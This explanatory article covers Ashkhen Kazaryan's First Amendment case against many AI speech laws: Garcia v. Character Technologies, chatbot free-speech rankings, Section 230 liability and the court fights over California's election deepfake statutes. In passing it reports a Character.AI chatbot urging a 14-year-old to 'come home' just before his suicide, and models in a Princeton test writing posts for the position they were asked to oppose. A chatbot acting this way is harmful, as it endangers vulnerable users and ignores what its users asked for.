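# Ashkhen Kazaryan on First Amendment limits to AI regulation and deepfake laws

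## Who Kazaryan is and the free speech rules she relies on

Ashkhen Kazaryan is a lawyer who works on US free speech and technology policy. She is a Senior Legal Fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Her main claim about artificial intelligence is that the First Amendment protects speech that people make with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. She argues that most laws aimed at such speech must meet the same tests as laws on any other speech. Her argument bears on laws in several states that restrict election deepfakes (images, audio or video made or altered so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not), on lawmakers' proposals for mandatory labels on AI content, and on officials' pressure on AI companies over the answers their chatbots give.

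### Career and outlook

Kazaryan earned her first law degree at Lomonosov Moscow State University in 2012 and a master's degree at Yale Law School in 2016, according to The Future of Free Speech's *Ashkhen Kazaryan*, her official biography. Going by the dates in Stand Together Trust's *Ash Kazaryan*, she became director of civil liberties at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank in Washington, in July 2016. She then moved to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, where she led content regulation work for North and Latin America and was policy lead on Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from most liability for content that others provide. She was later a senior fellow at Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded. Her work at Meta gave her direct experience with Section 230, but because the company depends on the statute, it is also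 a reason to check her claims for it against other people's accounts.

Much of Kazaryan's work at The Future of Free Speech consists of filings to regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the attorney general of Missouri. She also writes for newspapers. In one article, she accuses the Missouri attorney general of jawboning AI companies, which means using informal government pressure to make them change or suppress speech.

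She is also a fellow at Freedom Forum, a nonprofit that promotes the First Amendment. In an interview there, she explained the history behind her position. She said that new technologies upset settled ideas about communication, and that governments have seen each one, from the printing press to broadcast radio, the internet and generative AI, as a chance to reassert control. "Time and again," she said, "these attempts have been struck down in court."

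The record supports her on the internet and video games. The Supreme Court struck down federal limits on indecent material online in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and a California law against selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Broadcast radio is a poor example. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Court upheld federal rules that made broadcasters give airtime to people they had attacked on air, partly because radio frequencies were scarce. Film had no First Amendment protection between 1915 and 1952. In 2025, the Court upheld the federal law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. It also upheld a Texas law that year requiring age checks on websites where a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, as Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of American speech law. Courts have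 often stopped governments from controlling a new medium, but sometimes decades late and with real exceptions, so the case for AI has to rest on the legal tests and not on history alone.

### How courts test a law on speech

The First Amendment reads "Congress shall make no law … abridging the freedom of speech". The Fourteenth Amendment extends this rule to the states, so it also limits California statutes and Missouri officials. It does not bind private companies. If a chatbot refuses to write a joke about a senator, or a social network deletes a post, the user has no First Amendment claim against the company. Kazaryan told Freedom Forum that people commonly get this wrong, and summed up the point as "Freedom of speech is not the freedom of reach!" The First Amendment does apply when an official coerces the company into refusing, because the government is then suppressing the speech.

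In a hypothetical mayoral race, a man posts online two weeks before the election that candidate Dana Holt has signed a secret deal to close the city's only hospital. He knows there is no deal.

Suppose first that he also plays his message from a loudspeaker van at midnight, and the police fine him under an ordinance against amplified sound after ten. The ordinance is content-neutral because it applies whatever the van is broadcasting. Courts give such laws intermediate scrutiny. The city must show that the ordinance serves a substantial government interest and leaves people other ways to get their message out. It must also show that the ordinance is narrowly tailored, meaning that it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but the ordinance need not be the least restrictive rule possible. The fine would almost certainly stand. Commercial speech such as advertising also gets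 intermediate scrutiny, although misleading advertising gets no protection.

Suppose the state prosecutes him under a statute that forbids false statements about candidates. A court has to look at what he said to apply the statute, so it is a content-based law, one that applies to speech because of what it says. Courts presume such laws unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the state must pass strict scrutiny by showing that the statute serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. An honest election is a compelling interest by most accounts. It is harder to show that the statute is the least restrictive means, since Holt can deny the story, reporters can check it and the hospital can publish its contracts. A statute that punished only false attacks on members of the governing party would be even harder to defend, because it would discriminate by viewpoint,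 which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues describe as the form of content discrimination that the Court regards as most egregious.

Strict scrutiny is very hard to pass but not impossible. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, a content-based rule that covered a small area and had a long history behind it. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's statute against knowing or reckless falsehoods in campaigns. The court accepted that Ohio had a good reason to act but found the law poorly tailored, in part because the state's procedure did not guarantee a ruling before election day or screen out frivolous complaints early, and because the law covered even trivial falsehoods.

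### Speech outside the protection, and lies inside it

The First Amendment gives some kinds of speech no protection, or almost none. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues list incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, fraud, defamation, obscenity and child sexual abuse material. Small changes to the post about Holt would move it into one of these categories.

- If the man adds that Holt took a bribe to close the hospital, she can sue for defamation, a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. As a candidate she must also prove that he knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a rule that dates from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).
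- If he asks readers for $20 each to save the hospital and keeps the money, he commits fraud.
- If he urges an angry crowd outside her office to burn it down now, and the crowd is likely to do it, that is incitement.
- If he tells her in earnest that he will come to her house and hurt her, that is a true threat.

None of this depends on whether he typed the words himself or had a chatbot write them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech advocacy group, similarly argues that liability for fraud belongs to the person who commits the unlawful act, not to the instrument. The formulation is FIRE's rather than Kazaryan's, but it matters for AI laws generally because every harm that an existing category covers weakens the case for a new statute.

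The original post fits none of the categories. It is a lie about what a politician plans to do, and *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) addressed whether the government may punish a lie simply because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely said at a public meeting that he was a retired marine and held the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having military decorations. The government argued that such false statements deserve no constitutional protection, but the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The First Amendment has no general exception for false statements.

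But the six justices did not agree on a test. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, applied something close to strict scrutiny. He observed that public ridicule had already dealt with Alvarez, and that the government could publish a database of genuine medal holders instead of jailing impostors. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, used a milder test that weighed the harm to speech against the statute's purpose, and concluded that a narrower statute could achieve the same purpose. Congress passed one in 2013, which covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

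Both sides of the deepfake debate can use a passage on politics in Breyer's opinion. He thought a false statement was more likely to change people's behaviour in an election than elsewhere, which favours regulation, but he also thought prosecution was more dangerous there, since a prosecutor could swing the result. Kazaryan cites *Alvarez* among her authorities in *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission*. The case gives her solid support for saying that falsity alone does not remove protection, but it helps her less when a state can show a specific and serious injury, because two of the six votes came from justices who were prepared to uphold a better-drafted law under a test easier to meet than strict scrutiny.

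The state might instead leave the post alone but order the man to add a line saying that election officials dispute it. This is compelled speech, which the government forces someone to make, such as a mandatory label or disclaimer. Courts are generally as suspicious of it as they are of bans, because making a speaker add words changes the message. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. Kazaryan relies on that decision to argue that government may not compel "balance" from a private speaker. Courts allow more room for plain factual disclosures in commercial advertising, and much of the argument about AI labels is over how far that allowance extends.

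Holt might prefer to sue the website that carried the post. Section 230 blocks most such suits, because the man supplied the content and the site only hosted it. The man is still liable. If a chatbot had written the lie at his request, it would be much less clear who supplied the content, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues treat how Section 230 applies to generative AI as an open and complicated question.

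### The report *That Violates My Policies*

Their survey of American law is a chapter in *That Violates My Policies*, The Future of Free Speech's largest study of AI and speech, published in October 2025. Half of the study ranks the laws of six jurisdictions on AI-generated content, covering elections and political speech, hate speech, defamation, explicit content and copyright. The other half ranks chatbots from eight developers. Both use international human rights law as the benchmark rather than the First Amendment, and under that law restrictions on speech must be necessary and proportionate. The United States' first place is a judgement about how much speech its rules leave free. It does not establish that American courts will treat AI output as protected speech, which the chapter describes as a subject of continuing debate.

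Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues scored the six jurisdictions as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Score | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.8% | State laws on political deepfakes and other issues; heavy reliance on judges |
| European Union | 91.3% | Broad hate speech rules; poorly defined "systemic risk" provisions |
| Brazil | 85.8% | A pending AI bill with vague definitions |
| Republic of Korea | 70.0% | Strict defamation law |
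| India | 58.5% | Over-removal of lawful speech; selective enforcement |
| China | 12.0% | Compulsory conformity with "socialist core values" |

The gap of two and a half points between the United States and the European Union is small given how sharply The Future of Free Speech criticises the Union. In its press release *New Report* (2025), the organisation warned that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act could push companies to restrict lawful political content to avoid penalties.

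To assess the chatbots, the researchers read usage policies, checked what companies disclose about training, and ran more than 500 prompts asking for arguments and social media posts from particular viewpoints on contested issues. xAI's Grok 4 came first with 65.2%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 (60.3%), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (58.6%), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.4%) and Meta's Llama 4 (57.9%). Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 45.8%, and two Chinese models came last, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 31.5% and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 21.9%. Grok 4 earned a perfect score on the prompts, so it must have lost points on the other measures, and the overall ranking is a limited guide to whether a chatbot will answer. No developer disclosed its training datasets, and most companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were vague.

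Outright refusals had become rare by 2025, but Princeton University researchers found a subtler failure in their part of the study. When they asked for posts opposing a given position, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. American law allows a company to build a chatbot that behaves like this. The First Amendment problem arises if a government orders the company to build one or to stop.

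A second edition followed in 2026, and the two editions together examine 12 countries and regions, twice the 2025 number. In *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, Calvet-Bademunt (2026) reports that governments often control chatbots through existing rules, such as national security or anti-state propaganda laws, rather than through new AI laws. He adds that foreign rules can reach American voters because many companies apply one set of policies worldwide. According to its abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Calvet-Bademunt on AI and Free Expression in the EU* (2026), the chapter on the European Union now also covers minors and surveillance. The chapter credits the AI Act with protecting expression in one respect, by limiting facial recognition, but criticizes European governments and courts for accepting restrictions on contentious speech too readily.

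Kazaryan was not an author of the 2025 report. Isabelle Anzabi, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama wrote its United States chapter. They thanked her and the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff for comments and said any remaining errors were their own. The Future of Free Speech lists the 2026 edition among the publications on her biography page but does not name a chapter or say what she did. The scores and the chapter's conclusions are her colleagues' work, so evidence of her own position has to come from what she has filed, published and said under her own name.

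## Why she holds that AI-generated speech is protected

Kazaryan sets out her position in two short texts. One is an explainer for general readers on AI and the First Amendment. The other is a comment she filed with the Federal Trade Commission on July 30, 2026, opposing a proposed policy on accuracy in AI systems. Neither text lays the argument out as a list of premises, but together they contain the following one:

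1. AI is a tool and has no free speech rights. The rights at stake belong to the people and companies who create it and use it.
2. A person who uses AI to produce or share speech is still speaking.
3. Developers exercise editorial discretion, the protected freedom to select, arrange and present speech, when they choose training material, shape a model's behaviour and set policies for its output.
4. Users have a right to receive the output.
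5. The ordinary limits on speech still apply.

Kazaryan concludes that a law aimed at AI-generated speech must pass the same tests as a law on any other speech, including strict scrutiny if it is content-based.

The claims about users, developers and recipients are independent, and any one of them is enough to bring the First Amendment into a case. A critic who defeats the claim about developers still has to answer the claim about recipients. But the claims are not equally strong, and some disputes involve only one of them.

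In the mayoral race described earlier, for example, a retired bus driver who dislikes Dana Holt asks a chatbot for a satirical speech in her voice. The chatbot writes a three-minute speech in which Holt promises to end hospital waiting lists by closing every building where a sick person might wait. He cuts a paragraph, sharpens the ending, reads the speech aloud at a public meeting and posts the text online, where his neighbours read it.

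### The user and the tool

In her explainer, Kazaryan notes that no court has found that AI programs have the same free speech rights as people. Judge Anne Conway made a similar point in a footnote to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 ruling in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death. She wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights, citing a 1983 appeals court decision that said the same of Blackie, whose owners exhibited him as a talking cat.

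The bus driver is a person, so he can raise the First Amendment as a defence if prosecutors charge him over the speech. Satire of politicians has strong protection. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a public figure recover damages for a crude parody that no reasonable reader would have taken as fact. Kazaryan argues that courts protect expression whatever tool the speaker uses. This is true of printing presses and film cameras, but a camera does not write the script, so a human speechwriter is a better comparison. When politicians deliver words that other people wrote for them, the speech is still theirs too. The bus driver likewise made the text his own by editing, reading and posting it.

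If a user asks a chatbot for a speech, laughs and closes the window, it is less clear that the reply is protected as his own expression. His request is his own speech, but he has not yet used the reply to say anything to anyone. Kazaryan treats generating text as part of a person's expressive activity, and adds that the First Amendment also covers gathering information for that purpose. This is plausible for someone drafting a speech, but it fits less well when someone spends an evening talking to a chatbot for company. In that case, the argument has to rest on the developer's rights or on the user's right to receive speech.

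### The developer's choices

Kazaryan relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to argue that the First Amendment protects AI developers. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media companies could remove, demote or label posts. NetChoice, a trade association, brought a facial challenge, arguing that the laws were invalid in general and not only as applied to a particular party. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan explained in the majority opinion that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a mix of views it prefers.

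Kazaryan argues that AI developers exercise the same discretion as the social media companies in *Moody*. This is a reasonable extension of the case, but those companies were arranging existing posts, while a language model produces new text. That difference might strengthen the developer's claim, since a publisher's right to its own articles is at least as strong as its right to choose among other people's. It might also weaken the claim if nobody at the company chose the text.

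She has sometimes stated the rule more broadly than the Court did. At a Cato Institute conference in February 2026, she said that algorithms are "just tools" through which platforms exercise editorial discretion, and that the Supreme Court had said so, according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026). The majority in *Moody* was discussing algorithms that carry out a company's content standards, and it expressly left aside feeds that respond only to what users do online.

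Her other authority, *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), concerned a system that answers queries, which makes it closer to a chatbot. Pro-democracy activists in New York sued Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for leaving their work out of results shown in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the suit because he considered Baidu's choice of results an editorial judgement. His ruling does not bind other courts. The case was also easier than most chatbot cases would be. The activists alleged that Baidu had excluded their work on purpose, for political reasons, so there was no doubt that somebody had made a choice.

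*Zhang* also shows that this right does little for users, who have no constitutional complaint when a chatbot refuses their requests. In the example, the right belongs to the developer, which could invoke it if the state ordered the chatbot to mock candidates or to add a paragraph giving Holt's side.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about cases in which the human choice is harder to find. She reasoned that when a company's staff write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She raised but did not answer the question of whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a company's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model determine what is hateful.

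The usual reply is that people make many choices before a model produces a word. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, told the Cato audience that training a chatbot involves "a lot of human, intentional decisions", as Medill on the Hill reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argued in a *Garcia* brief, filed with the Center for Democracy and Technology, that judges who picture a chatbot as a thinking robot overlook the human choices behind its words. The two groups explained how language models work to show the court where those choices come in. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at TechFreedom, where Kazaryan used to work, goes further in *AI + 1A* (2026). He says that demanding a human choice behind each output is unworkable as well as legally wrong. His paper is the fullest defence of the view he and Kazaryan share.

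These replies work well for a developer's general rules but less well for single sentences its model writes. A company that trains its model to avoid taking sides on abortion has made the kind of choice Barrett was looking for, and a law against that policy would interfere with it directly. But no employee decided that Dana Holt should threaten to close the waiting rooms. Sometimes the output contradicts what the company presumably wanted, as when posts in the Princeton test argued the opposite of what the researchers had asked for, and that is hard to call an editorial decision. Kazaryan's argument about developers is therefore strongest against government demands that a company change its policies, which is what her filing is about, and weaker as a defence to a lawsuit over one answer.

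### The right to receive the answer

An argument based on the reader's rights avoids much of this difficulty because it does not require an author. Its main precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a federal law, the Post Office had to hold back communist political propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who was due to receive an issue of the *Peking Review*, sued instead, and the Supreme Court held that the requirement violated his First Amendment rights as the addressee. The Court did not have to decide whether a Chinese publisher had such rights. Kazaryan quotes Justice William Brennan's concurrence, which warned of "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

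In the example, the neighbours hold this right. If the state made residents register before they could open AI-written satire, any of them could sue, even if the bus driver and the developer had given up. The bus driver has the same right when he first reads the chatbot's draft. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies the right to a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis and a tenant who asks about her legal rights. Neither means to publish anything, so the right to receive matters more to them than the right to speak.

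In her filing, Kazaryan claims somewhat more than the precedents support. She writes that the Court has recognised a right to receive expression "conveyed through innovative methods", and cites *Lamont* and three other cases. Only one of them, *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), was about a new medium. It struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) was about contraception, and *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which overturned a man's conviction for having obscene films at home, was partly about privacy in the home, as Barthold concedes.

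A bigger gap is that people wrote or filmed the material in all these cases. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model generates text, nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. The output may still get some protection because of the people who read it, but he thinks that protection is weaker without a protected speaker, and state regulation of it would not have to pass strict scrutiny. If Salib is right, the First Amendment would still apply to AI safety laws, but courts would uphold many more of them.

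Barthold answers that the text's effect on the reader matters, not its origin. Sunstein's position in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) is more cautious but still close to Kazaryan's. He writes that AI is not human, but that restrictions on it might raise serious constitutional problems if they affect human speakers or readers, and that courts should still ask whether a restriction targets a viewpoint, a subject or neither.

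*Lamont* does not settle the disagreement. It shows that a reader's right can defeat a federal law, but the Court ruled on the narrow ground that the government may not require people to make an official request for their mail, and it did not say how strict a test other laws would have to meet. Salib's position seems weakest for laws that discriminate by viewpoint. A statute against chatbot answers critical of the governor would harm readers equally whether a person or a machine wrote the answers, and a court seems very unlikely to review it leniently because they had no author. His argument is much more plausible for a rule about, say, dosage advice.

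Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that users have a right only to whatever output remains after the government has regulated the developer. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made a bookseller liable for an obscene book even if he did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who feared liability would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A developer under a vague duty would presumably limit its model's answers in the same way.

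### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A court faced several of these arguments in *Garcia*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home to her right away, and the chatbot urged him to do so. He then killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing in part that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech.

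In May 2025, Judge Conway accepted part of this argument, holding that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. Its lawyers relied on analogies to video game characters and social media, which have First Amendment protection, but Conway complained that they had not explained how a language model resembled either. She found the model closer to Barrett's AI moderator, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to call its output speech "at this stage".

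Barrett was asking whether an AI tool's decision to delete someone's post expresses the platform's views. AEI objects to Conway's use of Barrett because *Garcia* was about words newly generated for a user, and because the rights Conway had just allowed the company to assert were the users' own. This is a good objection. If the right belongs to the reader, it is odd to make it depend on whether the company made an expressive choice. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory, and notes that a defendant cannot automatically appeal when a federal court refuses to dismiss a case.

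The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which remains one trial judge's provisional view. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, contrasts it with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive. With so little case law, Kazaryan's statement in her explainer that AI-generated content is "generally afforded the same First Amendment protections" as other content is better read as a prediction than as a description of current law. Her 2026 filing states more bluntly that generative AI outputs are protected expression, and it does not mention *Garcia*.

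### Regulating the design instead of the words

Conway's ruling also gave regulators a way to avoid the question. Garcia complained about what the chatbots said, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway allowed product liability claims over such design choices to proceed, but not claims that arose from the ideas in the conversations.

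Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, has argued for a related kind of regulation, laws that make app stores verify their users' ages. MacFie (2026), in *RECORDINGS*, lists him with Kazaryan and Barthold on a panel at State of the Net, a Washington policy conference, on February 9, 2026. The panel discussed how the First Amendment should work in a world of algorithms and AI, according to Tech Policy Podcast's *The New Frontiers of Speech*.

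Supporters of such laws argue that an age check leaves adults free to read anything and does not dictate what a chatbot says. The 2025 decision on Texas's age checks supports this argument, since the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny. But that decision depended on the sexual material involved, which states may keep from minors. Most chatbot conversations don't contain such material, and in *Brown*, the video game case, the Court refused to let California create a new category of speech forbidden only to children. Barthold thinks that banning AI companions for minors would fail strict scrutiny, although he accepts that states have some narrow room to act.

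Kazaryan's premises allow part of this. A duty to provide a button for reporting problems has little to do with anybody's message. But human mannerisms include a character's way of talking, which can hardly be separated from what the character says, and a rule against a chatbot expressing affection would apply to it because of its words. Conway's distinction between design and ideas is useful for the age check and the button, but much less so for the most important complaint in the case, that the boy had come to believe in the character.

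### Who is liable for the output

Kazaryan's position has a drawback for AI companies under Section 230. The law protects them only for content that someone else provided, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as its provider. The more firmly a company claims a chatbot's answers as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them.

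An appeals court has already used *Moody* in this way. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" shown in videos that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned that if choosing videos is the platform's own expression, then its recommendations are its own speech and Section 230 does not cover them. A chatbot's developer is in a worse position than TikTok, which had not made the videos, because the chatbot composed the answer itself.

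Kazaryan accepts most of this consequence. She told a 2025 conference that Section 230 probably does not cover a completely new answer from a chatbot (Sherman, 2025, *Future of Speech Online*). She saw an argument for protection if a user asks for a paragraph from each of five websites and the chatbot merely copies them out, but said it would depend on the case. In her explainer, she also writes that platforms may be responsible for content their own AI tools generate. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said the law was not originally meant for generative AI. Miers is more worried about a blanket exclusion, which she argues could spread to the ranking and editing of other people's posts.

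This makes Kazaryan's view more consistent than the one a company's lawyers might prefer, which treats the output as the company's speech when a state wants to regulate it and as a third party's when someone sues. Her view also addresses a serious concern about immunity raised by Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar. He warned in a 2023 paper that protecting AI companies from libel suits over AI output would "completely cut off any recourse" for its victims, according to Reason.

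Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* argues that civil lawsuits may limit chatbots more than legislation does, because developers who fear damages will withhold useful advice. It draws on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and sued its publisher. The appeals court rejected their claims, partly because authors and publishers who faced such suits might withhold useful information.

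Even without Section 230, AI companies could still win some libel cases, because plaintiffs would have to satisfy the First Amendment's rules. Suppose the chatbot adds a line to the bus driver's satire stating as fact that Holt took $40,000 from a construction firm, and the driver believes it and posts it. Under *Sullivan*, Holt would have to prove that the defendant knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Holt could sue both the driver and the company and quite possibly lose both cases. The driver may honestly have trusted the chatbot. The company could not easily blame a third party for a claim its own model invented, but none of its employees saw the sentence before the driver did.

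## Election deepfake laws in California and other states

Holt would be unlikely to win a libel suit, which is one argument for new laws on election deepfakes. Twenty states have passed such laws, according to *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026). Shapanka points out in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules and that the states have not settled on a common approach. California passed three laws in 2024, and two of them were challenged in court, where judges applied the tests that Kazaryan relies on.

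### The three California laws

AB 2839 forbids anyone to distribute, knowingly and with malice, an election communication with "materially deceptive" content. That means audio or visual media digitally created or modified so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. The law covers a depiction of a candidate only if it shows her doing or saying something she did not and is reasonably likely to harm her reputation or electoral prospects. It also covers fake depictions of officials, voting machines and ballots if they are likely to undermine confidence in an election result.

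California's ban on candidate deepfakes runs for 120 days before an election, and its other bans continue for 60 days afterwards. Anyone who receives the content can sue for damages, even if the defendant only reposted it. Satire and parody are legal if they carry a label disclosing the manipulation. On a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text.

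AB 2655 applies to platforms with at least a million users in California. They must give residents a way to report deepfakes and must answer each report within 36 hours. If a post meets the law's definition, the platform must remove it within 72 hours of the report. Earlier in the campaign, and for some advertisements, it must label the post instead. Candidates, officials and government lawyers can seek a court order against a platform that leaves a post up, but the law gives no remedy to a user whose lawful post is taken down.

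AB 2355 is much narrower. It requires political committees, but not individuals, to disclose when they have used AI to generate or substantially alter an advertisement, and the state's campaign finance regulator enforces it. When Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles, supporters promoted his campaign with AI videos they had made themselves. According to National Law Review, AB 2355 did not apply to these supporters because they were not committees.

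### Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of her voice says she is "the ultimate diversity hire" and spent four years learning from a "deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video without that word, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. He signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day.

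Kohls posted the video 102 days before the election, so it would have fallen within AB 2839's window if the law had been in force. Harris never said the words, Kohls knew that, and a video calling a candidate incompetent is presumably likely to harm her. It is unclear whether a reasonable person would take the video for a real advertisement. The script is absurd, but the voice is convincing, and most viewers probably saw it through Musk's post.

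The satire exception would not have helped Kohls, because it required a label on the screen and his was in the title. He told the court that a label of the required size would cover the whole frame.

### The October 2024 injunction

Two weeks after Kohls sued, Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but thought the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". It required no actual harm, and somebody might consider almost any altered content harmful to a candidate's prospects. He suggested that even an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout could break the law if it made people doubt an election result.

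Mendez also found that the satire label was compelled speech and too burdensome, although he wrote that a narrow enough labelling rule might be constitutional. He left one such rule in force, which neither side had raised and which he considered reasonable on its face. It required spoken disclosures in audio-only content at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in between. The exception was small because the rule came from the part of the law on candidates who make deepfakes of themselves.

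### The ruling on AB 2655

X Corp., which owns the social network X, and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655. On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled for them under Section 230, without deciding whether the law violated the First Amendment. Section 230 prevents a state from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's posts. Mendez reasoned that removing a post is something publishers do, and that labelling one resembles editing it. The reporting duty depended on those two requirements, so it was invalid too. He also held that it conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects platforms that give users tools to restrict objectionable material.

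He doubted that platforms could comply in any case, because they could not know what every candidate had said. He put the number of candidates in the 2026 cycle at 866 or more. That figure seems too high, because the breakdown in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) includes 539 county and city clerks, whom the law covers as election officials, not candidates. His concern about over-removal is more persuasive, because under AB 2655 a platform can be taken to court for leaving up an unlawful fake but risks nothing by removing a lawful joke.

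The court entered judgment on August 20 and barred California from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble. The state then agreed not to enforce it against any other service that Section 230 covers. In return, Kohls and the other political content creators who had sued let the court leave their First Amendment claims undecided.

### The judgment against AB 2839

By then, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who posts political memes, had joined Kohls's case. Mendez gave them a final victory on August 29 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

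Mendez found that AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint because it prohibited fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that made her look heroic. The second finding is debatable, since defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods and courts do not regard it as viewpoint discrimination. Mendez answered that AB 2839 went well beyond defamation law because it required no proof of injury and let almost anyone sue. The outcome did not depend on this point, because both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied.

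California again proved that its interest was compelling. Mendez cited the robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. He listed several:

- enforcing existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright
- punishing only lies about facts such as the date or place of voting
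- punishing only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters
- letting only the candidates whom a falsehood harmed bring a lawsuit
- paying for public education, or encouraging fact-checking

California argued that the label on satire was like a campaign finance disclosure, which courts review under a milder test. Mendez disagreed because the rule made comedians add words to creative work, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the type-size rule, but he replied that the remaining law would require labels on jokes and not on fakes meant to be believed. The audio rule he had spared in 2024 failed for a similar reason, since it singled out candidates who depicted themselves.

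He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects. The state's lawyers had trouble applying the law. In 2024 they said that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, but at the 2025 hearing they took no position on whether AB 2839 covered it.

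The judgment only stops state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs. Other satirists can cite it, but in principle a private recipient could still sue one of them in a state court, which would not have to follow a federal trial judge's ruling.

### The appeal

California did not appeal the AB 2839 judgment, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). It appealed the AB 2655 ruling on September 19, 2025, in Ninth Circuit case 25-6138. The state asked the court to reinstate the law in January 2026, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Its opponents filed their answers on March 11. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

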